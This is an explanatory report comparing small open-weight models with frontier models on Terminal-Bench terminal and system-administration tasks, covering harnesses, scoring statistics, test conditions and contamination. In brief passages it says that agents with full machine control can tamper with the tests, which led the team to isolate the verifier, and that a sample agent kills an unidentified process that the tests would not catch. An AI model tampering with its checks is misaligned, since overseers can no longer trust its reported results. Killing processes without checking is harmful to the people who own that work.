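# How well small AI models handle terminal work, system administration and environment setup

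## What is a terminal task, and what counts as a small model?

A terminal agent is an AI system that operates a computer by typing commands and reading the text that comes back, much as a system administrator does. Its work includes installing the libraries a program needs, configuring a web server, stopping a process that has used up all the memory, and finding out why a service crashed overnight. Most of the attention goes to agents built on frontier models, the strongest language models available at a given date, which normally run in data centres. Other models are small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card. Many of these are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it. Anyone who wants to keep an agent on their own hardware needs to know whether such a model can do operational work reliably. The answer also affects whether an agent could keep its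 own machine running without relying on a data centre.

### The shell and the agent loop

A shell is a program that reads a line of text, runs the program named in it, and prints the result. For example, the line `df -h` prints how full each disk is. When a program ends, it returns a number called the exit code, which is 0 for success and anything else for failure. People often use "terminal" and "shell" interchangeably, but in *Terminal Agents*, a survey of the field, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define the terminal as the layer that carries text in and out, and the shell as the program that interprets the commands.

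A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs another program, called a harness, to pass its commands to the shell and return the output. Terminus 2, the reference harness released with version 2.0 of the Terminal-Bench benchmark, is about as simple as a harness gets. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model receives the current contents of the terminal and must answer in a fixed format with four fields: an analysis of the output, a plan, the commands to type next, and a marker for whether the task is complete. The harness types the commands into the session as keystrokes and sends the new output to the model. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task complete or time runs out.

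Changes to the machine persist throughout the attempt. If the third command deletes a configuration file, that file is still missing when the thirtieth runs. The model's only information about the machine comes from the transcript, a growing record of its commands and their output. An installer can add thousands of useless lines to that record, so the harness also has to determine how much of the history to send each time. The full record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, is called a trajectory.

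Bin and colleagues count work as a terminal task only if it meets three conditions: commands are the main means of progress, their output shapes what the agent does next, and taking the terminal away would change the work substantially. Writing an installation script in one go, without finding out whether it ran, fails the second condition. Their survey also divides competence in the terminal into seven parts. One of them, "runtime and environment management", covers preparing, configuring, maintaining and repairing dependencies, services and background processes, which makes up most operational work. Another part covers diagnosis and recovery from failure.

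### What is inside a task

The most used tests of this work belong to Terminal-Bench, a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute. Each of its tasks is a folder, and Pi and colleagues list four components in it:

- an instruction in ordinary language, which describes the goal;
- the recipe for a container, an isolated software environment (made with the program Docker) that looks from the inside like a small Linux machine of its own;
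- a verifier, meaning a set of automatic tests that check whether the task is done;
- a reference solution, which shows that at least one way of doing it works.

The agent receives the instruction and access to the inside of the container. Every attempt starts from an identical copy of the container, so changes made in one attempt cannot affect the next. The container also protects the host computer. The Terminal-Bench team built its first harness on the assumption that agents were too unreliable to run outside a sandbox.

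An invented task shows how the parts fit together. Its instruction is: "The web server nginx on this machine will not start. Make it serve the folder /srv/site on port 8080, and leave it running." (A port is a numbered channel on which a program listens for connections.) A competent attempt might go like this.

| Command | What it does | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `nginx -t` | checks the server's configuration | unknown directive "lisen" in site.conf, line 2 |
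| `sed -i 's/lisen/listen/' /etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf` | corrects the spelling in the file | none |
| `nginx` | starts the server | port 8080: address already in use |
| `ss -ltnp` | lists the programs that hold ports | port 8080: python3, process 412 |
| `kill 412 && nginx` | stops that process, then starts the server | none |
| `curl -s localhost:8080` | requests the page | the site's front page |

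The model now marks the task complete, and the verifier runs. Suppose it runs three tests, which check that something answers on port 8080, that the answer matches the front page in the folder, and that the program answering is nginx. All three pass, so the attempt counts as a success. An agent that stopped after the second command would have received no credit, even though it had correctly diagnosed and repaired a real fault, because the server would still be down.

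*Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an overview by Snorkel AI, which contributed tasks, explains that the tests check only the final state of the container and ignore the commands that led to it. Agents can therefore solve a task in ways its author never thought of, but they can also do harm that the tests miss. In the invented task, the agent killed process 412 without finding out what it was. On a real server, that process might have been a colleague's work, and the test result would be the same unless the task's author had written a test for it.

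### How much memory a small model needs

In this report, a "small model" has up to about 35 billion parameters in total and, when compressed, fits on one consumer graphics card or a small workstation. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. For the model to run at full speed, the graphics card has to hold all of them in its memory, and well-equipped consumer cards have 24 or 32 GB.

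Developers commonly publish parameters at 16 bits each. At that precision a model of 27 billion parameters needs 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB, which is far too much for such a card. Quantisation means storing each parameter with fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy. At 4 bits the sum becomes

27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 billion bytes, or 13.5 GB.

Real files are somewhat larger. *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* (2026), a comparison of open-weight models, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B at 16.8 GB in a common 4-bit format. That is about 5 bits per parameter, because the format keeps some of the more sensitive parameters at higher precision and stores scaling factors with the rest. A 24 GB card then has about 7 GB left, and the model needs much of that as working memory for the transcript, which gets long in terminal work.

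Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts, total and active. Their parameters are divided into many groups, and the model uses only a few groups for each token (a word or piece of a word). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters in total, with about 3 billion active per token. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires, so this model does roughly a ninth as much work per token as the 27-billion-parameter model and can run a good deal faster on the same card. It saves no memory, though, because the next token may need different groups. *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* lists its file size as 22.1 GB, which is a tight fit on a 24 GB card.

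This is why the definition uses total parameters. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has only 32 billion active parameters but a trillion in total, and its 4-bit file takes up 621 GB. Such comparisons pair the size of a compressed file with a score from the public leaderboard, and that score may not have come from the compressed copy.

### Counting successes

The simplest score is pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Testers therefore usually run the whole set several times and average the results. The average is still a pass@1 score, but it varies less by chance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes leaderboard scores this way in its guide *Terminal-Bench*. Terminal-Bench's official instructions call for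 five attempts at each task.

Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. For one task, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.6 and k = 5, pass@k is about 99%, while the chance that all five attempts succeed is 0.6^5, or about 8%. Pass@k is the right measure when someone can discard failed attempts and recognise a successful one, as a developer with a fresh container and a set of tests can. It doesn't suit an agent working on a live server without those resources, because the first attempt changes the machine that the second would run on.

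Readers also can't calculate a benchmark's pass@5 from its pass@1 alone. An average pass@1 of 60% might mean that the agent has a 60% chance of solving each task, or that it always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, four more attempts would not raise the score.

### The versions of Terminal-Bench

A Terminal-Bench score means little without the version number. The benchmark has had five main releases, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives their dates and task counts.

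| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | first release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | harder tasks, stricter checking |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | new set of tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, others repaired |

The first version of Terminal-Bench needed replacing within months, partly because agents improved and partly because some of its tasks were unsound. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) gives the example of a task to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. Version 2.0 dropped that task and some of the easiest ones. It came with Harbor, a program that starts the containers, runs the agents in them and collects the results.

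Version 2.0 also had defects, despite the stricter checking. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited it in *Benchmarks as Software* and found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) sorts these into three kinds. Nine tasks relied on something on the internet that had since changed. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. In others, the instruction and the tests didn't match. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests required the dialect of a different system, Spark. Version 2.1 fixed all 28 tasks.

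The repairs changed the scores unevenly. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* shows Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rising from 58% to 70.1% in one harness but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in another, while GPT-5.4 mini fell by a point in one of its two harnesses. No fixed adjustment can therefore convert a 2.0 score into a 2.1 score. The order of the agents hardly changed, however. Buchanan and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.958 across 19 agents, where 1 would mean an identical order. Comparisons between models on version 2.0 therefore still have some value, even though faulty tasks caused some of the recorded failures.

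For version 3.0, the team replaced the tasks with a new set. Terminal-Bench reports that Anthropic's Fable 5, in the same harness, solves 83.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 and 33.8% of those in version 3.0. The team also moved the verifier into its own container. An agent with full control of a machine can tamper with tests that run on it, and the separation prevents many such tricks.

The team now maintains the benchmark continuously, as it would software. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks. Two had become too easy to distinguish between models, two were tasks that models refused to do, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The release also repaired 19 tasks by the team's count (Snorkel AI counts 20) and set a uniform limit of eight hours per attempt, so that frontier models rarely run out of time. Terminal-Bench also adopted a numbering rule with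 this release. If the first number changes, the tasks or the agents' resources have changed, and testers must run their agents again. If the second changes, only the verifiers have changed, and testers can regrade stored attempts. A change in the third number doesn't affect scores.

By late November 2026 the official run command named version 4.1.0. If the team followed its own rule, that release changed the verifiers but not the tasks, so it would be a much smaller change than any between the main releases. Scores still need the full version number, and Shaw (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, asks developers to cite the exact version when they publish a result. A careless reader could compare Qwen3.6-27B's 59.3% on version 2.0 with the 64.8% that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached on version 4.0, and conclude that a model running on a gaming card had nearly caught up. Fable 5's score dropped 50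 points between versions 2.1 and 3.0, which gives some idea of how wrong that conclusion would be.

Operational work is also only a small part of what these scores measure. Of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, Snorkel AI counts nine as system administration and five as debugging, compared with 26 as software engineering. With only nine system administration tasks, passing or failing one changes the score for that category by 11 percentage points. Version 3.0 covers a wider range of work, including finance, engineering drawings and musical scores.

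Continuous revision makes the task set less useful for comparing small models. The team retires a task once every model in the latest generation, from the largest to the smallest in each family, solves it five times out of five. This makes sense for comparing frontier models, but it removes the tasks that weaker models were most likely to solve. As the set gets harder, more of the weaker models score near zero.

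Terminal-Bench Lite, whose full name is OpenThoughts-TBLite, is meant to measure improvements in small models that version 2.0 is too hard to show. Harbor's *openthoughts-tblite* credits it to the OpenThoughts Agent team, Snorkel AI and Bespoke Labs. According to Nous Research's *OpenThoughts-TBLite Evaluation Environment* (2026), a model such as Qwen3 8B solves under 1% of version 2.0, so a small improvement makes no visible difference to its score. The Lite set's 100 tasks are sorted by how often Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, solved them. It solved the 40 easy tasks at least 70% of the time and the 8 extreme tasks less than 10% of the time, with 26 medium and 26 hard tasks in between. "Easy" therefore means easy for Haiku 4.5, and a model with different strengths might well sort the tasks differently. Some tasks are clearly operational work, such as repairing inherited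 file permissions or installing scientific software. Scores on the Lite set are higher than scores on version 2.0 by design, so they need a separate label, as scores on any other version do.

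## How many terminal tasks do small models complete, compared with frontier models?

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, small models solve between about 1% and 40% of tasks, depending heavily on when they came out. In *TMAX* (2026), Ivison, Yin and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington independently tested five of Alibaba's Qwen models, using the same simple harness and three attempts at each of the 89 tasks. TMAX is a method for training terminal agents, and these scores predate that training. Qwen3-8B solved 0.9% of the tasks. In the next generation, Qwen3.5, the 2-billion-parameter model solved 1.5%, the 4-billion model 16.5%, and the 9-billion model 21.0%. Qwen3.6-27B solved 42.7%, or about 38 tasks.

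The same comparison includes hosted models, which run on a company's own servers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 29.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 31.9% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 53.4%. Qwen3.6-27B scored 13 points above Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and 11 below Sonnet, its mid-sized one. None of the three hosted models was its company's strongest. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, for example, is larger than Sonnet 4.6.

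For the hosted models on version 2.0, Ivison and colleagues used the best official leaderboard entry from either of two plain harnesses instead of running the models themselves. This makes the Qwen scores less comparable with Claude's than with one another. They did run Haiku 4.5 on Terminal-Bench Lite, the easier set, where it scored 60.8% with an early version of their harness. Qwen3.5-9B scored 41.9% with an early version, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 74.2% with the finished one. The three models rank in the same order on version 2.0, which is some reassurance that the leaderboard figures have not distorted the ranking.

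### Newer models against bigger ones

Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, scored 0.9%. Qwen3.5-9B, which is almost the same size and came out less than a year later, in early 2026, scored 21.0%. The 4-billion-parameter model of the newer generation is half the size of Qwen3-8B but solved about 18 times as many tasks. Ivison and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a shorter context window, about 41,000 tokens, at least when they tested it on version 2.1, where it scored 1.1%. This may have lowered its score, though Nous Research's figure for the model is just as low.

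Newer small models also scored about as well as much larger models from 2025. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 120 billion parameters and scored 18.7% on the leaderboard, slightly below Qwen3.5-9B. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and scored 39.6%, slightly below Qwen3.6-27B. Both gaps are too small to mean much. For someone choosing a model for a home machine in 2026, the release date would have been more informative than the parameter count.

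Within a generation, larger models still score much higher. Qwen3.5 scores 1.5% at 2 billion parameters and 16.5% at 4 billion. *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* lists 41.6% for the 27-billion model and 49.4% for a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters in total. These last two figures seem to be Alibaba's own, so they are only roughly comparable with the first two. The gains from size still appear to shrink as models grow. Going from 27 to 122 billion parameters added about 8 points, while the next generation's 27-billion model gained about 18 over its predecessor, reaching 59.3% on the same list.

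That 59.3% is well above the 42.7% that Ivison and colleagues measured for the same model on the same version. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* attributes two other figures on the list to Alibaba: 51.5% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 42.9% for Google's Gemma 4 31B. The gap is wider for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. According to AI-Radar's *Qwen Models Challenge Giants on Terminal-Bench 2.0*, it entered the public leaderboard at 24.6%, with a margin of 3.2 points, in a harness called little-coder. Qwen3.5-9B entered at 9.2%, less than half of what it scored for Ivison and colleagues. Harnesses, time limits and hardware differ between runs, so it is safest to compare models only within one tester's results.

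### How much of a difference is chance

Ivison and colleagues made TMAX-9B by training Qwen3.5-9B further on terminal tasks. It scored 33.0% on version 2.0. They describe it as outperforming Haiku 4.5, which scored 29.8%, but the difference is about three tasks out of 89 and could easily be due to chance.

A rough estimate treats each task as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "solved" with probability p. The standard error of a score from one run of n tasks is then

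√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.33 × 0.67 / 89) ≈ 0.050,

or 5 percentage points. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured score, so a single run at 33% is compatible with anything from about 23% to 43%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the institute's own version of the test, provides a check. GPT-5-mini scored 31.5% on it, with a reported standard error of 5.0 points.

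The difference between two scores has a larger error than either score alone. For single runs at 33.0% and 29.8%, the error would be √(5.0² + 4.8²), or about 7 points, while the observed difference is 3.2 points.

Repeating the run helps, but only up to a point. Suppose that the agent has its own chance of success pᵢ on each task i, and tries every task k times. The square of the standard error is then

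Var(pᵢ)/n + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(nk).

The second term comes from chance variation between attempts at the same task, so more attempts shrink it. They don't shrink the first term, which comes from the choice of tasks, because another 89 of the same kind might have suited the agent better or worse. If an agent always solves the same third of the tasks and never the rest, the error in estimating its success rate on similar tasks is still 5 points after a hundred runs.

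Published margins of error usually cover only the variation between runs. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* attributes the margins on its version 4.0 results to this variation. Ivison and colleagues give Qwen3.5-9B a score of 20.5% on version 2.1, with a standard error of 1.7 points over three trials, where the coin-toss formula would give 4.3 for one run. The smaller number is closer to right for comparing two models on these particular tasks, since an unlucky choice of tasks hurts both models. The larger number is more appropriate for predicting how a model will do on somebody's own server, provided the server's problems resemble the benchmark's.

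### Near parity on version 2.1

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, and its score on version 2.1 looked close to the frontier. Alibaba's Qwen team reports 73.0% for the model and 78.2% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at its "Max" setting, a difference of fewer than five tasks. The team also reports 63.4% for Qwen3.6-27B and 51.7% for Muse Glimmer-30B, another model of about the same size. All four scores come from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and competes with the developers of the other two.

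Independent tests by Vals AI, which ran almost every model in the Terminus 2 harness, gave different results. On its Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, as of 1 October 2026, Qwen3.8-27B scores 58.4%, Sonnet 4.6 scores 57.3% and Haiku 4.5 scores 43.8%. Opus 5.5 leads with 87.6%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 87.3%. The scores are multiples of 1/267, which fits three attempts at each of 89 tasks. If so, Qwen3.8-27B had only three more successful attempts than Sonnet 4.6 out of 267, which is effectively a tie. It trailed Opus 5.5 by 29 percentage points, more than four standard errors even if each score had come from a single run of the 89 tasks.

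Alibaba's test conditions seem to have raised scores for every model, which partly explains why it found near parity where Vals AI found a gap of 29 points. Alibaba reports 64.0% for Qwen3.7-Plus, one of its own hosted models, while Vals AI reports 52.8%. Alibaba's score for Opus 4.6 is also higher than both scores Snorkel AI shows for that model on version 2.1. So there's no clear sign that Alibaba handicapped its rival, although its scores exceed those from Vals AI by somewhat more for Qwen3.8-27B (14.6 points) than for Qwen3.7-Plus (11.2).

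The other part is that the comparison was with Opus 4.6, which was several releases old by then. In Vals AI's runs, its successors scored 68.5% (Opus 4.7), 71.9% (Opus 4.8), 84.6% (Opus 5) and 87.6% (Opus 5.5). A small model that had nearly caught up with Opus 4.6 would still have been well behind the frontier at the time. Going by Vals AI's numbers, it is fairer to say that by August 2026 a model for a single graphics card had matched the mid-tier Claude model of February 2026, which is still fast progress.

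The table gives the scores on both versions, in percent. "Alibaba" marks figures that Alibaba reported or, for some version 2.0 entries, appears to have reported.

| Model | Released | 2.0, outside | 2.0, Alibaba | 2.1, outside | 2.1, Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 0.9 | | 1.1 | |
| Qwen3.5-2B | early 2026 | 1.5 | | 1.9 | |
| Qwen3.5-4B | early 2026 | 16.5 | | 15.5 | |
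| Qwen3.5-9B | early 2026 | 21.0 | | 20.5 | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | early 2026 | | 41.6 | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | spring 2026 | | 42.9 | | |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | spring 2026 | 24.6 | 51.5 | | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | spring 2026 | 42.7 | 59.3 | 43.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | | | 58.4 | 73.0 |
| *Hosted models* | | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 29.8 | | 43.8 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 53.4 | | 57.3 | |
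| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 58.0, 62.9 | | 63.8, 70.1 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | | | 87.6 | |

The outside figures for the Qwen models come from Ivison and colleagues, except those for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the leaderboard, and Qwen3.8-27B, from Vals AI. Opus 4.6's figures are from the two harnesses in Snorkel AI's comparison. Ivison and colleagues' scores barely changed between versions 2.0 and 2.1, although the repairs to the benchmark raised Opus 4.6's score by up to 12 points. They ran the containers on a commercial service for version 2.0 and on their own computers for 2.1, and they note that software installed faster on the commercial service, so fewer attempts ran out of time. The slower machines could have hidden a real gain, so the similar scores don't show that small models would have failed the broken tasks anyway.

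In the Vals AI results, Qwen3.8-27B used 1.12 million tokens per task and took about 15 minutes, while Opus 5.5 used 270,000 tokens and took 6 minutes. At commercial prices, the small model also cost more, $0.68 per task compared with $0.50. Someone who runs it on their own GPU avoids the per-token charge but still has to wait for the output.

### What happens on the harder versions

In July 2026, the Terminal-Bench team replaced the benchmark's tasks in version 3.0, which revealed differences between models that version 2.1 had hidden. Terminal-Bench gives scores for six models on both versions. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, fell from 75.7% on version 2.1 to 14.3% on version 3.0, a larger drop than Fable 5's 50 points. Fable 5's lead over Luna grew from 8 points to almost 20, and it solved more than twice as many of the new tasks as Luna did.

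The launch results for version 3.0 covered eight models, none of them small. The lowest score was 5.1%, or about four of 74 tasks, for GLM 5.2, a successor to the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. In Vals AI's runs of version 2.1, all eight models scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B, with GLM 5.2 ahead by 9 points. Qwen3.8-27B would therefore probably solve only a few percent of version 3.0, and a score above Luna's 14% would be surprising.

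A model's score on version 2.1 only loosely predicts how it will do on harder tasks, though. Grok 4.5 and GLM 5.2 tied at 67.8% on version 2.1 in Vals AI's runs, but Grok 4.5 solved 17.8% of version 3.0, more than three times GLM 5.2's share. The two ran in different harnesses on version 3.0, which may explain some of the gap.

Frontier scores rose quickly in the following months. In late November 2026, the top three models in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, an outside measurement, were Kimi K3.1 Pro (67.2%), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (64.1%). The test has only 66 tasks, so a single run at 65% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, too large to rank the three reliably. The rise from about 34% in July reflects both better models and changes to the test, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

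The newest results for small models are on version 4.1, which kept the tasks of 4.0. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026. According to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, the model scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B in Alibaba's own comparison on 10 benchmarks, including version 4.1. It also scored higher than Inkling 2 Mini, a similar-sized model from outside China, on 11 of 12 benchmarks and tied on the other.

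The new model may not count as small. Its name gives 35 billion parameters, but Qwen's download page lists 57 billion. 智东西's headline figure of 18 GB of memory fits the lower number, since 35 billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 17.5 GB. At the same precision, 57 billion would take up 28.5 GB, too much for a 24 GB card.

Artificial Analysis also combines Terminal-Bench 4.1 with eight other tests, covering areas such as office work, coding, physics and factual recall, into one index of general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives that model 20 points, against a median of 11 for comparable models. 智东西 reports 25 for Qwen4-35B-A3B, 20 each for Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.3-33B, 26 for the much larger Mistral Large 4 and 28 for GPT-6 Luna. These outside measurements put the best small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, close to GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheap hosted models. GPT-6 Luna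 is itself well behind the frontier, as Vals AI measured it at 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, over 14 points below Opus 5.5.

This evidence doesn't include a small model's score on version 4.0 or 4.1, and an index of nine tests is only a rough substitute. But all the indirect evidence suggests that small models trail the best ones. The near parity in Alibaba's table disappeared when outsiders ran the same tasks and compared against newer models. Models with similar scores on version 2.1 were further apart on version 3.0, where the weaker ones lost most of their score. Qwen3.8-27B is probably not within 5 points of the best models on version 4.0.

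A very low score on these versions would also need to be interpreted carefully. If an agent attempts 66 tasks once each and solves none, its true success rate could still be as high as about 4.5%. Two small models that score 2% and 5% might differ by only two lucky attempts. Such scores can show that small models are far behind the frontier, but not whether either model can do a particular basic task, such as restarting a web server.

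### Saturation, or training aimed at the benchmark

Version 2.1 is nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost all of its tasks and have little room left to pull ahead. The highest score Artificial Analysis measured is 91.4%, for a version of Fable 5.1, which leaves fewer than eight tasks unsolved. In Vals AI's list, 27 of 76 entries are above 70%. The repairs also brought the benchmark closer to saturation, since Terminal-Bench found no task afterwards that every agent failed. Vals AI has stopped running version 2.1 on new models.

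Saturation makes a weaker model look closer to the frontier, even when the test is fair. If two models both solve the same 65 tasks, those tasks can't separate them, even if one model solves them much more easily. This explains well why the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna is as small as 8 points. It doesn't by itself explain the 5-point gap between Qwen3.8-27B and Opus 4.6, because Vals AI found that Qwen3.8-27B was well below the top of the same benchmark. That gap is probably small more because Opus 4.6 is an older model and because of Alibaba's test conditions.

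Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.8-27B 20 points on its index at the highest level of reasoning, 18 at medium, 16 at low and 10 with reasoning switched off. The time per task rises from 13.3 minutes without reasoning to 28.8 at the highest level. A commenter on the model's download page, under the title *Bench maxed*, warned others not to be fooled by the table of results and complained that Alibaba had made the highest level the default. But anyone who downloads the model can use the same setting and get the better performance if they are willing to wait.

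A more serious possibility is that the public tasks, or solutions to them, got into the training data. Snorkel AI notes that the Terminal-Bench site uses a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, to ask developers to leave its data out of training. This only works if developers filter for the string. Outside testing by Vals AI wouldn't catch the problem, because Vals AI uses the same tasks as Alibaba and a memorised answer would help equally in both tests.

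When training data is public, researchers can check it for benchmark tasks. Ivison and colleagues searched for any run of 13 consecutive tokens shared by a training task and a task description from version 2.0 or the Lite set. They found no matches in their own data, and matches in at most 0.5% of tasks in six other public training sets. This check would miss a reworded task, and nobody outside Alibaba can run it on Qwen3.8's training data.

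Qwen3.8-27B seems to have improved at more than Terminal-Bench. Qwen reports that it scores 42.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, up from 13.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of a graphical desktop, the score rose from 63.9% to 84.3%. Both gains are larger than the 10 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These are again the developer's own numbers, but the model also scores well above others of its size on the outside index, which uses mostly newer tests. Qwen probably trained the model on tasks similar to those in Terminal-Bench, since developers report the benchmark so widely, but such training can improve real skill as well as the score.

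New tasks offer the cleanest test because models are less likely to have trained on them, but this becomes less true the longer the tasks have been public. The tasks in version 3.0, most of which carried over into 4.0 and 4.1, became public in July 2026, a month before Qwen3.8-27B came out and five months before Qwen4-35B-A3B. They had little time to enter the first model's training data and much more time to enter the second's. That could explain some of the newer model's lead on version 4.1, though its 5-point gain on the whole index suggests that much of the improvement is general.

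## How much do the harness, time limits and hardware change the score?

Alibaba reports 63.4% for Qwen3.6-27B on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Ivison and colleagues measured 43.6% for the same model on the same version, a difference of nearly 18 tasks out of 89. The lower score is level with outside measurements of Claude Haiku 4.5 on that version, and the higher score is level with those of Opus 4.6 in the lower-scoring of its two harnesses.

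Qwen states only the harness, "Terminus", for the 63.4% score. Alibaba Cloud's announcement *Qwen3.6-27B* describes the test conditions more fully for that model's 59.3% on version 2.0, and Alibaba may well have used similar conditions for the 63.4%.

| Condition | Alibaba, 2.1 | Alibaba, 2.0 | Ivison and colleagues, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 63.4% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| Harness | Terminus | Terminus 2 | their own, based on mini-SWE-agent |
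| Time limit | not stated | 3 hours | each task's own |
| Machine for the task | not stated | 32 processor cores, 48 GB | their own sandboxes |
| Context | not stated | 256,000 tokens | not stated (65,536 in training) |
| Runs | not stated | 5 | 3, on 88 of the 89 tasks |

Chance and the missing task explain almost none of the gap. The standard error on the 43.6% is 1.9 points, and adding the 89th task would change the score by less than a point. The harness probably doesn't explain the gap either. Ivison and colleagues found Terminus 2 harder for small models than their own harness, so the difference in harness should have lowered Alibaba's score.

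Time and hardware explain much more. The best evidence is *TB2 evaluation progress* (zhiyuanhusf, 2026), a log of test runs on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The user ran Qwen3.6-27B twice on version 2.0, both times in Terminus 2. With 24 processor cores, 48 GB of memory and 12 times the normal time limit, the model scored about 59.5%, close to Alibaba's published score. Under the tasks' own limits, it scored about 45.5%.

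These were single runs, and the generous one lacked results for one to four tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on a software engineering benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A drop of 14 points is probably too large to be luck, even on a smaller set of tasks. But the two runs don't show how much of the drop came from time and how much from cores or memory. The user also ran 8 attempts at once in the first run and 20 in the second, which would have slowed the model in the second run if both used the same graphics cards.

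Under the normal time limits, Ivison and colleagues measured 42.7% on version 2.0, within three points of the 45.5% zhiyuanhusf measured with a different harness. Under generous limits, zhiyuanhusf's result was close to Alibaba's. The limits therefore probably account for most of the gap on version 2.0, and presumably on 2.1 as well. Ivison and colleagues list a shorter context among the reasons their results may fall short of the best possible, but its effect is still unknown because none of these runs varied context length alone.

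### Plain commands and raw keystrokes

In the cleanest comparison of harnesses, Ivison and colleagues ran a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 96 of the 100 tasks in Terminal-Bench Lite, three times in each of four harnesses. It scored 49.4% in their own harness, 44.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 37.9% in Terminus 2 and 29.0% in OpenHands. The model's best score was 1.7 times its worst, with the same parameters each time.

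Their own harness and mini-SWE-agent both accept ordinary shell commands. Suppose that the model wants to write one line into a configuration file. In a plain-command harness it writes:

`echo "port = 8080" > app.conf`

Terminus 2 expects keystrokes inside a structured data format called JSON, so the same step becomes:

`{"keystrokes": "echo \"port = 8080\" > app.conf\n"}`

The model has to put a backslash before each inner quotation mark, and the `\n` at the end stands for the Enter key. If the model omits the `\n`, the command stays at the prompt without running, and the next keystrokes land on the same line. Mistakes are more likely in a longer script with its own quotation marks and backslashes, and a single one can make the whole reply unreadable to the harness. Timing is also harder. A plain-command harness usually waits for a command to end and then returns the output. With keystrokes,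 the model has to estimate how long to wait before checking the screen, and if an installation is still running, it has used up a turn.

Keystrokes let a model work in a text editor, answer an installer's questions or press Ctrl-C to stop a program. Plain-command harnesses handle interactive programs badly, and they often need a time limit on each command so that a command that never ends can't block the attempt. Ivison and colleagues set this limit to 120 seconds during training, but many installations would take longer.

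They attribute the lower scores in Terminus 2 to its more complex format, which they say is especially difficult for smaller models. This is plausible, but the evidence that small models lose more is fairly weak. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about 5 points on the Lite set when it moved from an early version of their harness to Terminus 2, while Qwen3.5-9B lost 11.5. Haiku's Terminus 2 score has a standard error of 3.9 points, so the two losses could be the same size. Keystrokes also can't fully explain the low scores, because the lowest score of all came with OpenHands.

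Results from other testers suggest that a harness can suit one model and not another. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) reports single runs of Qwen3.6-27B on version 2.0 in three more harnesses, and repeats earlier results for OpenAI's GPT-5. One of the three is Pi, a minimal harness unrelated to the researcher of that name.

| Harness | Qwen3.5-9B, Lite | Haiku 4.5, Lite | Qwen3.6-27B, 2.0 | GPT-5, 2.0 |
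|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues' own | 49.4 | 60.8 | 42.7 | |
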